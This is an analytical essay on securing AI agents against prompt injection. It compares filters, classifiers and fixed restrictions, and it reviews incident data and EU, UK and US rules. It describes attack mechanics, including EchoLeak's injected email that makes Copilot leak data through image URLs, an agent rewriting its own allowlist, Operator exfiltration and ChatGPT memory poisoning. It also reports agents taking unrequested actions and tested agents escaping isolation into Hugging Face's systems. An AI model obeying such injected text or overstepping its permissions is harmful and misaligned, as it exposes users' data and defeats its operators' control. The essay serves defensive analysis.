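Rashidi describes some evidence in favour of agents asking before they continue. One benchmark used 500 scenarios to measure how often coding agents take harmless but unrequested actions. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took such actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do. Stating the limits of a task at the start may therefore help a user more than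 approving each step.

### How far research designs have reached products

Google has described Chrome's critic as partly inspired by CaMeL, most recently in Berschadski's post of August 2026. But Chrome's planning model, unlike CaMeL's, reads web pages and chooses its next action based on what it finds. Google borrowed the idea of a trusted component that attackers can't address directly, but uses a model to judge actions, whereas CaMeL uses ordinary code.

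This fits a 2026 trade press claim that no mainstream agent framework had adopted CaMeL, although one browser is weak evidence about all the toolkits developers use to build agents. CaMeL's failure on AgentDyn may explain the slow uptake, since a browsing agent has to adapt its plan on almost every unfamiliar site.

Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version of Microsoft's FIDES, so at least one form of information-flow control has been used outside research. That doesn't mean Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office documents and email, uses it.

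Claude Code's auto mode has a feature that resembles FIDES's confidentiality rule. Before Claude uploads code, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because an upload that is routine in a team's private repository would be a leak in a public one. Auto mode gives this information to the classifier, which could still misjudge it, whereas FIDES would use ordinary code to apply a rule to it.

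AI products implement simpler ideas more fully. Lockdown Mode and the sandbox both limit what an agent can reach, and neither needs labels on every piece of data or a model that can write a complete plan. But both are optional, and they block some of the tasks people buy agents to do.

Researchers have also neglected many of the controls that companies ship. Rashidi cites a review of dozens of papers and deployed systems, which found that academics barely study approval prompts, policies set in advance and limits on permissions. Most of the evidence on Claude Code's approval prompts, for instance, comes from Anthropic, which replaced them. The review concluded that such controls leave users to choose between tiring of approval requests and letting the AI act without control.

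*Denylists*, which are lists of forbidden commands, are a common control. Researchers collected 1,709 of them from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around each one, and tried these in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Claude Code's deny rules could have the same weakness if a company uses them to ban particular wordings of a command, as the rules that missed `$A$B` did.

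YoloFS, another design in Rashidi's review, would require fewer approvals from users by making actions reversible. Its developers studied 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and keeps snapshots, so the user can undo mistakes. This would help if an agent deleted a file, but it can't retrieve data the agent has already sent to an attacker.

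Makers also have little independent research to help them choose between restrictions. The review covers five papers on isolating agents and six on controlling their permissions, and none compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Rashidi selected and sorted the papers alone, so he may have missed a comparison. If he didn't, nobody has measured whether a sandbox or fine-grained permissions would stop more attacks as a product's default.

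## What do security incidents show about which approach works?

Published incidents show in detail how both filters and fixed restrictions have failed in real AI products. But they can't show which approach prevents more harm, because many of the best-documented cases are researchers' demonstrations, and incident databases don't routinely record which defences a product had or how many similar products came to no harm.

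### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats and passing what it finds to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a company that develops guardrails, found a flaw they called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email. Most of what is publicly known about the flaw comes from the company's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, relies heavily on that account.

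The email contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents. The model would then put confidential details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

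Microsoft had a defence against each part of this attack:

| Defence | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Recognise malicious instructions before the model reads them | The email read like ordinary instructions to an employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from answers | It missed some less common ways of writing them |
| Image policy | Let the browser load images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request |
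| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

The classifier failed, as many recognisers do. The link filter and the image policy also failed, although they were ordinary code. The link filter looked for particular ways of writing a link, much like a list of forbidden commands. The image policy was a true restriction, since it blocked every site not on its list, but it didn't control which sites an approved service would contact on the browser's behalf, so it lacked complete mediation, the older computer security term for checking every access.

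Microsoft could fix some of these failures more fully than others. Once it knew about the Teams service that fetched outside addresses, it could close that route regardless of what later emails said. It could also train the classifier on the EchoLeak email, but an attacker could then write a different one. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect because their instructions could plausibly be meant for the person receiving them.

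EchoLeak provides less evidence about whether the maker or the customer should supply a defence, because Microsoft supplied all four. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Aim, Copilot's default configuration left most organisations at risk. Ravia says that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. He also says that Aim's guardrails can protect any product of this kind, but gives no test results.

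In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim cofounder Adir Gruss said the basic flaw was in the design of agents, which process trusted and untrusted data together. He thought the long-term remedy was to redesign either the models or the applications built on them, although he also saw a place for mandatory guardrails.

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found further problems in May and then completed the repair on its own servers. It told Goldman only that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral describe two changes. Copilot began to strip embedded images and the overlooked types of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. The second change addresses the mixing of trusted and untrusted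 text more directly, but it makes Copilot less useful when the answer is in a customer's email.

Reddy and Gujral also recommend wrapping outside text in special tags and telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. They call this strict partitioning, but it works only if the model complies. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated more than 95% of the time.

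A few weeks after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its general approach without naming EchoLeak. It separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Spotlighting and the injection classifier are probabilistic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, and says it designs its products so that some injections can succeed without harming customers. But it deterministically blocks only the "known" methods of leaking data, and EchoLeak used a route that Microsoft had overlooked.

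### Three leaks from one product

Researchers had found a similar flaw in Copilot a year earlier. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a prompt injection in an email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, using characters the user couldn't see. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Researchers reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

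A third flaw followed in June 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that combined instructions in a link with two ordinary web-security bugs. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so conventional phishing filters would probably not have flagged it, according to The Hacker News (2026). One click could have exposed emails, calendar details and company files. Varonis demonstrated the attack but reported no real victims, and Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its servers.

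All three attacks exploited Copilot's access to its user's private data and a route for sending that data out. Willison wrote about EchoLeak that he had already seen this type of attack in a dozen products. Microsoft says it looks for variants of reported flaws, yet researchers found new routes after the 2024 repair and again after the 2025 one. Closing routes one at a time seems to leave others open as long as the assistant has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

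Amazon stopped displaying links in Q for Business, its workplace assistant, in response to a similar flaw. This removes the attack route without any need to recognise malicious links, but users also lose legitimate ones.

Researchers have good reason to examine Copilot closely because it is a prominent product with access to valuable data, so three flaws don't show that it is less secure than its competitors. The two web bugs in SearchLeak suggest that some of these attacks depend on weaknesses outside the model. Developers could remove those weaknesses by building the surrounding software securely, even if the model still followed the attacker's instructions.

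### Eleven attacks on agents

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* looks for a pattern across products. It analyses eleven attacks, including the 2024 Copilot flaw but not EchoLeak, and identifies which of its five security principles each one broke. Its summary table and its descriptions of the cases give slightly different totals:

| Principle | Attacks, by the summary table | Attacks, by the case descriptions |
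|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | 3 |
| Human weakness | 2 | 1 |

The columns add up to more than eleven because most attacks broke several principles. The totals differ because the descriptions of three attacks, on ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI's browsing agent Operator and the code editor Cursor, don't match the table.

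The perfect score for information flow is less impressive than it looks. The paper counts a leak of private data as a violation, but in at least one case it also counts an agent accepting instructions from an unknown source. That happens in every prompt injection, so any collection of prompt injections would score 100% under the broader definition.

The individual cases are more useful than the totals. Amp, a coding agent, could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without approval, so a prompt injection could make it add a malicious command to the list. The developer can prevent this by giving the agent read-only access to the file, which requires no new research and doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's text as malicious.

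Claude Code already asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites. But it exempted one network command that an injection in a code file could use to leak passwords or access keys. Like EchoLeak's image policy, the restriction had a gap. Anthropic could close it by changing the list of exempt commands, although others on the list might have the same problem.

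Operator is harder to protect because visiting sites, copying and pasting are normal parts of a browsing agent's work. An injection in a bug report sent it to an attacker's web page and then to a site where the user was logged in. Operator copied personal details from that site and pasted them into the attacker's page. The paper argues against asking the user to confirm every visit. It favours tracking where the data came from, but says that nobody yet knows how to build this for language models.

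Most of the eleven attacks are researchers' demonstrations against real products, and none is evidence of how often criminals succeed. Ten of them come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace the Red is listed among the paper's affiliations. The collection therefore partly reflects what he chose to test and publish. Someone who studied false summaries or manipulated purchases would have collected different attacks, and different principles would have ranked highest.

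The paper claims that better system design could have prevented the attacks, but it doesn't test this by adding the missing restrictions to any of the products and repeating the attacks. It also says that its proposed defences for Copilot would give incomplete guarantees, partly because nobody can list every safe web address.

An advocate of model training could cite the same eleven cases as support. Each attack worked because a model acted on text from an attacker, so a model that never did so would have stopped all of them. No such model exists, nor does a practical system for tracking information through a model's reasoning. The cases favour restrictions most clearly where the restriction is already available, as with Amp's settings file.

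### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In 2026, OpenAI switched off some of its models' own safeguards for internal tests. External isolation failed to contain the agents being tested, and they got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, such incidents have increased doubts that any confinement can hold a capable agent. But the paper attributes the incident to incomplete enforcement, and argues that this is a reason to build the restrictions properly.

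The incident can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards before the isolation failed. We can't tell from it whether the usual safeguards would have prevented the break-in, or whether tighter isolation would have held without them. It does show that isolation a company relied on in tests can fail when it is the main defence.

No outside attacker directed the agents, so it is also unclear where the incident belongs in a comparison with EchoLeak. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) distinguishes security incidents, in which a malicious outsider harms an AI system, from safety incidents, in which the system harms others. Investigators need different information for each. A count that combined the two would mix failures to block attackers with failures to contain agents.

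### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database is a large public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Most of these reports can't help to compare defences against prompt injection, because the database covers every type of AI. Its cases include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error.

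Its standard fields record an incident's title, description and date, the system and company involved, and who was harmed, but not what defences the system had. Editors can add categories for the cause of a failure or an attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that editors fill these in inconsistently. A researcher who wanted to compare filters with restrictions would have to work out each system's defences from the attached reports, which are often news stories.

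The AI Vulnerability Database sounds closer to what is needed, but Krawczyk and colleagues counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website. One of the reports from 2025 describes a fault that isn't a security breach, in which a model judged the mood of a neutral sentence differently depending on which country the sentence named.

Official records of security vulnerabilities give each known flaw a CVE number, so that companies and researchers can refer to it unambiguously. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's entry for EchoLeak, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as command injection. The entry's one-sentence description is that an unauthorised attacker can disclose information over a network. It omits the classifier that missed the email and the route by which the data left.

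These records are also incomplete for cloud products. When a flaw is in software that customers install, the maker has to tell them to update it. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, and heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft published the record only for transparency. Another company could repair a similar flaw without customers needing to know.

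Severity scores don't solve the problem, because they measure how much damage a flaw could do rather than how much it did. Ratings of the same flaw can also differ. Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

Android's vulnerability counts were more informative than the AI records because they covered one product over several years, sorted the flaws by cause, and could be compared with the amount of code in each language. The AI records contain no equivalent data for types of defence.

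### Missing denominators

Calculating an incident rate requires dividing the number of incidents by the number of systems that could have had one. Suppose a database lists 30 breaches of products protected by filters and 10 of products that restrict what their agents can do. If 3,000 products use filters and 200 use restrictions, the breach rates are 1% and 5%, so the products with restrictions have a higher rate despite having fewer breaches.

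Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, suggest that better incident reports could reveal whether models without certain safeguards are disproportionately involved in harm. This would be valuable, but it would also require finding out how many models lack those safeguards and cause no reported harm.

It is also unclear what to count as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, whereas the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. EchoLeak could qualify as a near miss, but without a victim it wouldn't meet the EU definition. Sidhu and colleagues also say it is unresolved whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. Reddy and Gujral say that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. If an attacker had stolen data from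 500 of them through EchoLeak, the incident count could have risen by 1 or by 500.

Even a correct incident rate for each product would not account for its exposure to attack. An assistant that reads strangers' email all day gives attackers far more opportunities than one that searches a company's own manuals. A fair comparison would have to adjust for how much untrusted text each system reads, how valuable its data is and what actions it can take.

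### Incidents that nobody reports

Victims can't report data theft that leaves no visible sign. An EchoLeak victim would probably have seen nothing stranger than a broken image, and Copilot would have hidden which email was responsible. Microsoft said no customers were affected, but outsiders can't verify this because Microsoft controls the relevant server logs.

Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People therefore catch many incidents that monitors miss. But users notice an outage or a nonsensical answer more easily than a silent leak, so their reports may help least with the incidents that matter most for security.

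Monitoring also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies each suffer ten thefts. One has a monitor that detects eight, and the other happens to notice two. The company with the monitor appears to have four times as many incidents, although its security was no worse and it was much better placed to respond. Add-on monitors could therefore look harmful in incident data because they detect thefts that would otherwise go unrecorded.

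If a fixed restriction blocks an attacker's email without raising an alarm, nobody may learn that an attack took place. The prevented theft then doesn't appear in any incident database, so it isn't counted as evidence that the restriction works.

A lack of reported incidents doesn't prove that defences work. Pustozerova and colleagues find relatively few documented attacks on AI systems in ordinary operation, despite a large academic literature on such attacks. They cite research showing that criminals prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on models. A poorly protected agent may have avoided attack so far only because attackers had easier ways into the same company. But the research they cite dates from 2023 and 2024, and agents now have much more access to company systems, which makes them more attractive targets.

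### Careful companies use both approaches

A survey that asked a broad sample of companies about their defences and breaches could avoid some of these problems, because it would include companies with no incidents and so provide the missing denominator. But companies don't choose their defences at random. One that buys a good filter probably also limits its agents' permissions, installs updates quickly and trains its staff.

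Suppose a survey covers 1,000 companies, half of them careful and half careless. Each year 1% of the careful companies and 5% of the careless ones suffer a breach, and the filter makes no difference at all. Careful companies are simply more likely to buy it:

| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 400 | 100 |
| Careless companies | 100 | 400 |
| Breaches | 4 + 5 = 9 | 1 + 20 = 21 |
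| Breach rate | 1.8% | 4.2% |

The filter appears to cut breaches by more than half even though it does nothing. A survey of restrictions could mislead in the same way. The bias can also make protection look less effective than it is, because companies with the most valuable data attract more attackers and have more reason to buy protection, as do companies that have recently had a breach.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as company size, but carefulness is hard to measure. If nearly every careful company used both approaches, researchers would also struggle to separate their effects, because few companies would have only filters or only restrictions. A small difference between those groups could easily be chance. Copilot would be hard to classify because it had both an injection classifier and fixed limits on links and images when Aim found EchoLeak.

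### What a fair comparison would need

A useful study would start with a list of deployed agents rather than incidents. For each agent, it would record the model, the tools and data the agent can use, how much outside text it reads, and its defences. It would have to record separately whether each defence is built in or added on, and whether it recognises attacks or restricts actions. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a customer's policy check for the effect of filters.

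Investigators would then need to look for breaches equally hard in every group, including agents without monitors of their own, which requires detailed logs. Pustozerova and colleagues say there is no security reporting standard for AI agents, and recommend recording details such as an agent's tool calls, permissions and every change to its memory. They note that EU law requires some logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't specify these details. An attacker who corrupts an agent's memory gradually could remain undetected for more than six months.

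The best way to separate a defence's effect from the carefulness of the companies using it would be to assign defences at random. A vendor could switch on a new restriction for a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two halves before extending it to everyone. Careful and careless companies would then be about equally common in both groups.

Such a study would have to be large because breaches are rare. If p₁ is the breach rate without the new defence and p₂ the rate with it, the number of companies needed in each group is roughly:

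```
n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a defence that halves a yearly breach rate of 1%, the study needs about 4,700 companies in each group, or about 47,000 if the rate is 0.1%. Few vendors have that many business customers, and a vendor might reasonably hesitate to withhold a promising defence from half of them for a year.

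Investigators could plant harmless test injections in consenting companies' email and documents and check whether the agents act on them. This would give an answer sooner than waiting for criminals to attack, and the investigators would know the exact number of attempts. Anthropic did something similar when it showed hired testers dangerous commands, although that study compared human approval with a classifier. Planted tests would show how defences perform in real deployments, with real permissions and configuration mistakes. They would still cover only the attacks investigators had thought of, so someone would have to keep adapting the injections to each defence, as a determined attacker would.

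## Should the maker or the customer bear the work of securing AI?

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so every Copilot customer got the fix without doing anything. As far as Aim knew, no customer could have prevented the attack by changing a setting. A maker can change a product's design once for everyone, but a customer can usually only restrict the finished product, filter what it reads or monitor what it does.

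Suppose a maker could close a leak with 5,000 hours of engineering, or each of its 10,000 customers could block it with 10 hours of configuration. The customers would spend 100,000 hours in total, twenty times as much, and some would make mistakes or never do the work. Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the *cheapest cost avoider*, and often argue that this party should be liable for the harm.

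The maker isn't always the party that can do the work at the lowest cost, though. Microsoft can decide whether Copilot's answers may load external images, but it can't know that a customer keeps salary records in a badly named folder, or that an employee who changed teams last week should no longer see the budget.

### What governments asked of makers in 2023

Lai and Spring set out the position of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023). They argued that AI is a type of software, so its makers have the same responsibilities as other software makers. Makers must treat customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life, and the product must be secure out of the box, with little or no configuration or extra cost.

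Lai and Spring accepted that experts hadn't yet settled some best practices for AI, but wanted AI engineers to start with the existing ones, such as using memory-safe languages in programs that process model files and giving vulnerabilities CVE numbers. They thought attacks specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft a deceptive input or break into the ordinary software around the model.

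SearchLeak, which relied on two ordinary web bugs, supports that order of priorities. The order is less convincing for prompt injection against agents, because Bob's assistant could leak the budget even if all the conventional software around it worked perfectly. The premise that AI is software is also a better guide to who is responsible than to which methods will work. David C, for example, agrees that designers must limit the damage, but denies that they can cure prompt injection the way they cured SQL injection.

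In October 2023, CISA and its partners extended their general secure-by-design guidance to makers of AI systems and models. A month later, NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with 21 other agencies, according to Claire W's *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*.

NCSC and CISA make providers responsible for security because users typically can't see enough of a system, or don't know enough, to assess its risks. They count companies that build products on someone else's model as users. A firm that sells an office assistant built on a rented model is therefore responsible to its customers, and the model's developer is responsible to the firm.

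The guidelines favour built-in protection. Providers should put controls into their models and systems where possible, make the most secure setting the default, and restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger. Users should have to opt in to riskier capabilities. The guidelines also recommend guardrails on outputs "if necessary".

Under the guidelines, a provider that can't remove a risk should explain it to users and advise them on using the product safely. This rule is sensible if such risks are rare, but nobody can yet remove the risk of prompt injection from a general-purpose agent. A provider could therefore follow the guidelines, which have no legal force, and still pass much of the work back to its customers.

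### What the rules require now

Since 2023 the EU has adopted binding rules, while most other work has produced voluntary standards.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to *high-risk* systems, including many of those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The *provider*, usually the maker, must ensure that these systems comply. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and, "where appropriate", measures against manipulated inputs.

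Article 15 thus mainly prescribes an outcome, which a maker could try to achieve with training, filters or restrictions. The article doesn't rank these methods, and it doesn't cover many of the products in which researchers have found prompt injection flaws. David C's system for screening CVs would probably count as high-risk, but the assistant that emails Bob his budget probably wouldn't.

These duties were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them days before that date. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

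The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. A rule requiring "appropriate" security is flexible enough to cover new attacks, but a maker needs something more specific to show it has complied. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in Article 15 and hope their analysis will inform the standards.

The transition rules may discourage redesign. Cooley explains that if a type of system was lawfully on the market before the deadline, its maker can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't materially change. A significant redesign makes the full duties apply. If regulators treat an added filter as a minor change, a maker with an old product will have a reason to add the filter rather than redesign the product.

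The 2026 regulation is more explicit about responsibility in its ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. From 2 December 2026, a provider can't sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material unless it has reasonable safeguards. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and restricting use. Providers can choose among these built-in and add-on measures, but they have to prevent such output or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, and fix the safeguards if people get around them. A customer breaks the ban only by using the system to make such material, and isn't responsible for safeguards the provider left out.

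The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to requiring security by design in general. It covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must assess the risks and, where applicable, deliver products with a secure default configuration, limit the ways an attacker can reach them and provide security updates. The Act doesn't require any particular defence against prompt injection. It covers cloud services mainly where they are part of a product, so some assistants that run entirely online may fall outside it.

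Under the 2026 regulation, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* the same year. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces this standard to the UK code and the joint guidelines. The standard is also voluntary, but a customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

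ETSI divides the work among *developers*, who create or adapt a model or system, *system operators*, who deploy and maintain it, and *data custodians*, who control permissions to the data. One organisation can have several roles. A bank that builds its own assistant on a rented model is both a developer and an operator, so it can't leave all the design work to the model's developer.

Some of the standard's provisions concern design. Developers and operators must make systems that withstand adversarial attacks and give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Developers must also manage the risk from capabilities the product doesn't use, such as image input in a system that handles only text. Other provisions concern operation. For example, operators must log what users and the system do.

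ETSI also requires a developer who can't resolve a threat to tell the operator, who must include it in their own threat assessment and tell the end users. The notice should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it. A customer could use this provision to demand more than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. But the standard doesn't specify how hard a developer must try before declaring a threat unresolvable.

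In the US, NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Federal agencies already have to apply controls from that catalogue to their own systems, so the new versions could influence which products they buy. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents.

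| Rules | Whom they bind | Design or outcome | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Mostly outcome | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 for most systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Both, depending on the product's risks | Under the Act as adopted, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 and most others from 11 December 2027 |
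| UK code of practice | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Mostly design and operating practices | Available since January 2025 |
| ETSI's standard | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Mostly design and operating practices | Adopted on 8 December 2025, with national versions due by 30 September 2026 |
| NIST's guidance | No private company directly | Mostly design and operating practices | No general deadline |

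The rules that cover AI in the most detail are therefore voluntary, and the binding ones leave makers a lot of freedom. As of October 2026, a company that buys an ordinary AI office assistant can't assume that any law has required the maker to restrict what the assistant can do after a prompt injection.

### What only the customer can do

In September 2026, two security specialists published advice for companies that already run agents or are building them. Gee Rittenhouse heads agent security at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Eric Johnson is a fellow at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports their central rule as "The model is never the control," meaning that a company shouldn't rely on a model, or on instructions in its prompt, to enforce a limit.

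They apply this first to *retrieval*, the step in which a program finds documents for the model to read. Suppose a company's assistant answers questions about pay, and its system prompt tells it to show employees only their own records. The company could build it in either of these ways:

```
risky:  search all pay records → model decides what to reveal
safer:  search only records this employee may open → model answers
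```

In the risky version, an employee who persuades the model to ignore its instructions can see everyone's salary. In the safer version, the model never receives other employees' records, so it can't reveal them. The safer agent uses the permissions the company already keeps for its staff, and the maker can't know what those should be.

Many companies have set those permissions badly. A payroll file that everyone can open may cause no trouble for years because nobody knows it is there, but an assistant that searches everything the user can open will find it in seconds. Help Net Security's *LLM agent security needs more than guardrails* introduces a talk by Madhu Shashanka, chief scientist at the security vendor Concentric AI. He advises companies to correct such oversharing before they connect an assistant, arguing that an agent can't leak a file it can't read.

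The second control is to refuse every tool call that no rule allows, which Rittenhouse and Johnson consider the most important design pattern for agent security. A program outside the model evaluates each call, including what it would affect and what would happen if it went wrong. The customer might let Bob's assistant send documents to colleagues and a few named clients, but require a person's approval for anyone else. High-impact actions go to a person even if the agent is confident. Low-impact actions can run unattended when confidence is high, so the confidence score still affects how closely anyone checks an action.

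Progent, which works similarly, made an agent built on a small model fail many legitimate tasks. A company that writes rules by hand will probably do better on routine jobs, such as paying approved suppliers, than on open-ended ones, where nobody knows beforehand which tools the agent will need.

Neither control would have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack used documents the employee was allowed to open and sent the data out without a tool call, a route only Microsoft could close.

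Monitoring is the third part of the advice. A company should store every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter it, so that investigators can reconstruct how an agent reached a decision. It should also look for unusual behaviour, but software designed to monitor people raises false alarms about agents. For example, a coding agent working normally may start many programs at once, which looks like the behaviour of an intruder.

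Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend observing the riskiest agents for at least 30 days before adjusting the alarms. Help Net Security points out that these agents are running throughout that period. If someone has already compromised one of them, the company may record the attack as normal behaviour.

When an agent crosses a set threshold, software should suspend it without waiting for a person. The company can then revoke the agent's passwords, block outgoing connections, disable its tools and restrict its access to data. Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest measuring how many minutes a weakness stays exploitable before these controls contain it. But an agent can email a file in less than a second, so monitoring is better at limiting a long attack than at preventing the first leak.

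Even a customer with an excellent product needs these controls, because the maker can supply the tools to enforce a policy but not the facts the policy depends on. The customer knows who should read each file, which suppliers are genuine and which mistakes would be most damaging. Only the customer can see whether products from several makers together complete the lethal trifecta, which Rittenhouse and Johnson also warn against.

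The maker still has to make the customer's controls possible. A gateway can check a tool call only if the call passes through it. If an assistant runs entirely on the maker's servers, the customer can't add a check unless the maker provides a place for one. In a fair division, the maker would build the enforcement mechanisms, set strict defaults and close attack routes such as EchoLeak's, while the customer would decide who and what its agents may interact with.

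It is uncertain how many customers are ready to do their share of the work. AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse's summary of the advice, reports that 80% of organisations have adopted AI and 10% govern it. Help Net Security attributes those figures to McKinsey, and cites IBM's finding that organisations with a lot of ungoverned AI use paid $670,000 more per breach. Governing AI might not save them that much, since they may be careless in other ways too.

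AWS doesn't seem fully committed to keeping models out of enforcement. In another post, it describes a "security box" that sits outside the agent and enforces fixed rules on everything the agent exchanges with the world. But it also suggests that specialised AI agents might eventually replace some of those rules.

### Why makers may leave the work to others

A maker that releases a product early gains customers, but those customers bear much of the cost if it turns out to be insecure. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of a breach this year, and a breach would cost the customer $1 million and the maker $50,000 in repairs and lost sales. Preventing a breach is worth $10,500 per customer to the two of them together (1% of $1.05 million), but only $500 to the maker. A maker that considered only its own losses would reject a worthwhile safeguard that cost $2,000 per customer.

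NCSC and CISA warn that security often becomes secondary when development is fast. Lai and Spring expected pressure to adopt AI to push developers into *technical debt*, the later work that shortcuts create. They repeated a description of AI as the "high interest credit card" of technical debt. Google's cleanup of old web code showed how long such work can take.

Customers also push makers towards looser restrictions when they choose the product that completes the most tasks. They can see immediately when a restricted agent refuses to send an email, but they may never notice when it prevents a theft. A maker could therefore lose sales by choosing a safer default, which may be one reason the strictest settings in products such as ChatGPT are optional.

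A maker can also avoid a repair by classifying a reported flaw as intended behaviour, or as something other than a security problem. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind most of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, reported to OpenAI that outside content could plant false memories in ChatGPT that would affect later conversations. According to an Ars Technica article that September, OpenAI closed his report and labelled the flaw a safety issue rather than a security one. Rehberger then demonstrated that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac app send everything in the user's conversations to his server. OpenAI blocked that way of sending data out, but outside content could still plant memories, so users had to check their stored memories themselves.

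OpenAI's label was somewhat reasonable, because the first report showed a model treating something false as true, which no ordinary patch can rule out. But Rehberger then combined the same planted memory with a way to send data out, and could use it to steal data. A maker that judges each flaw separately can miss such combinations. Some reports describe behaviour that customers want, such as a coding agent running commands from a project's files, and removing it would make the product less useful. In those cases the maker should at least tell customers what it has decided not to fix, so that they can add their own restrictions.

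Other companies profit from the gaps that makers leave. VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike introduced two products at the 2026 RSA security conference: software that tries to stop agents from leaking data, and a monitoring service for companies that can't do the work themselves. AWS promotes its own threat-detection products in the post that summarises Rittenhouse and Johnson's advice. Makers and sellers of add-ons such as filters and monitors all have an incentive to exaggerate the security their products provide, so a buyer should want independent tests of both kinds of product.

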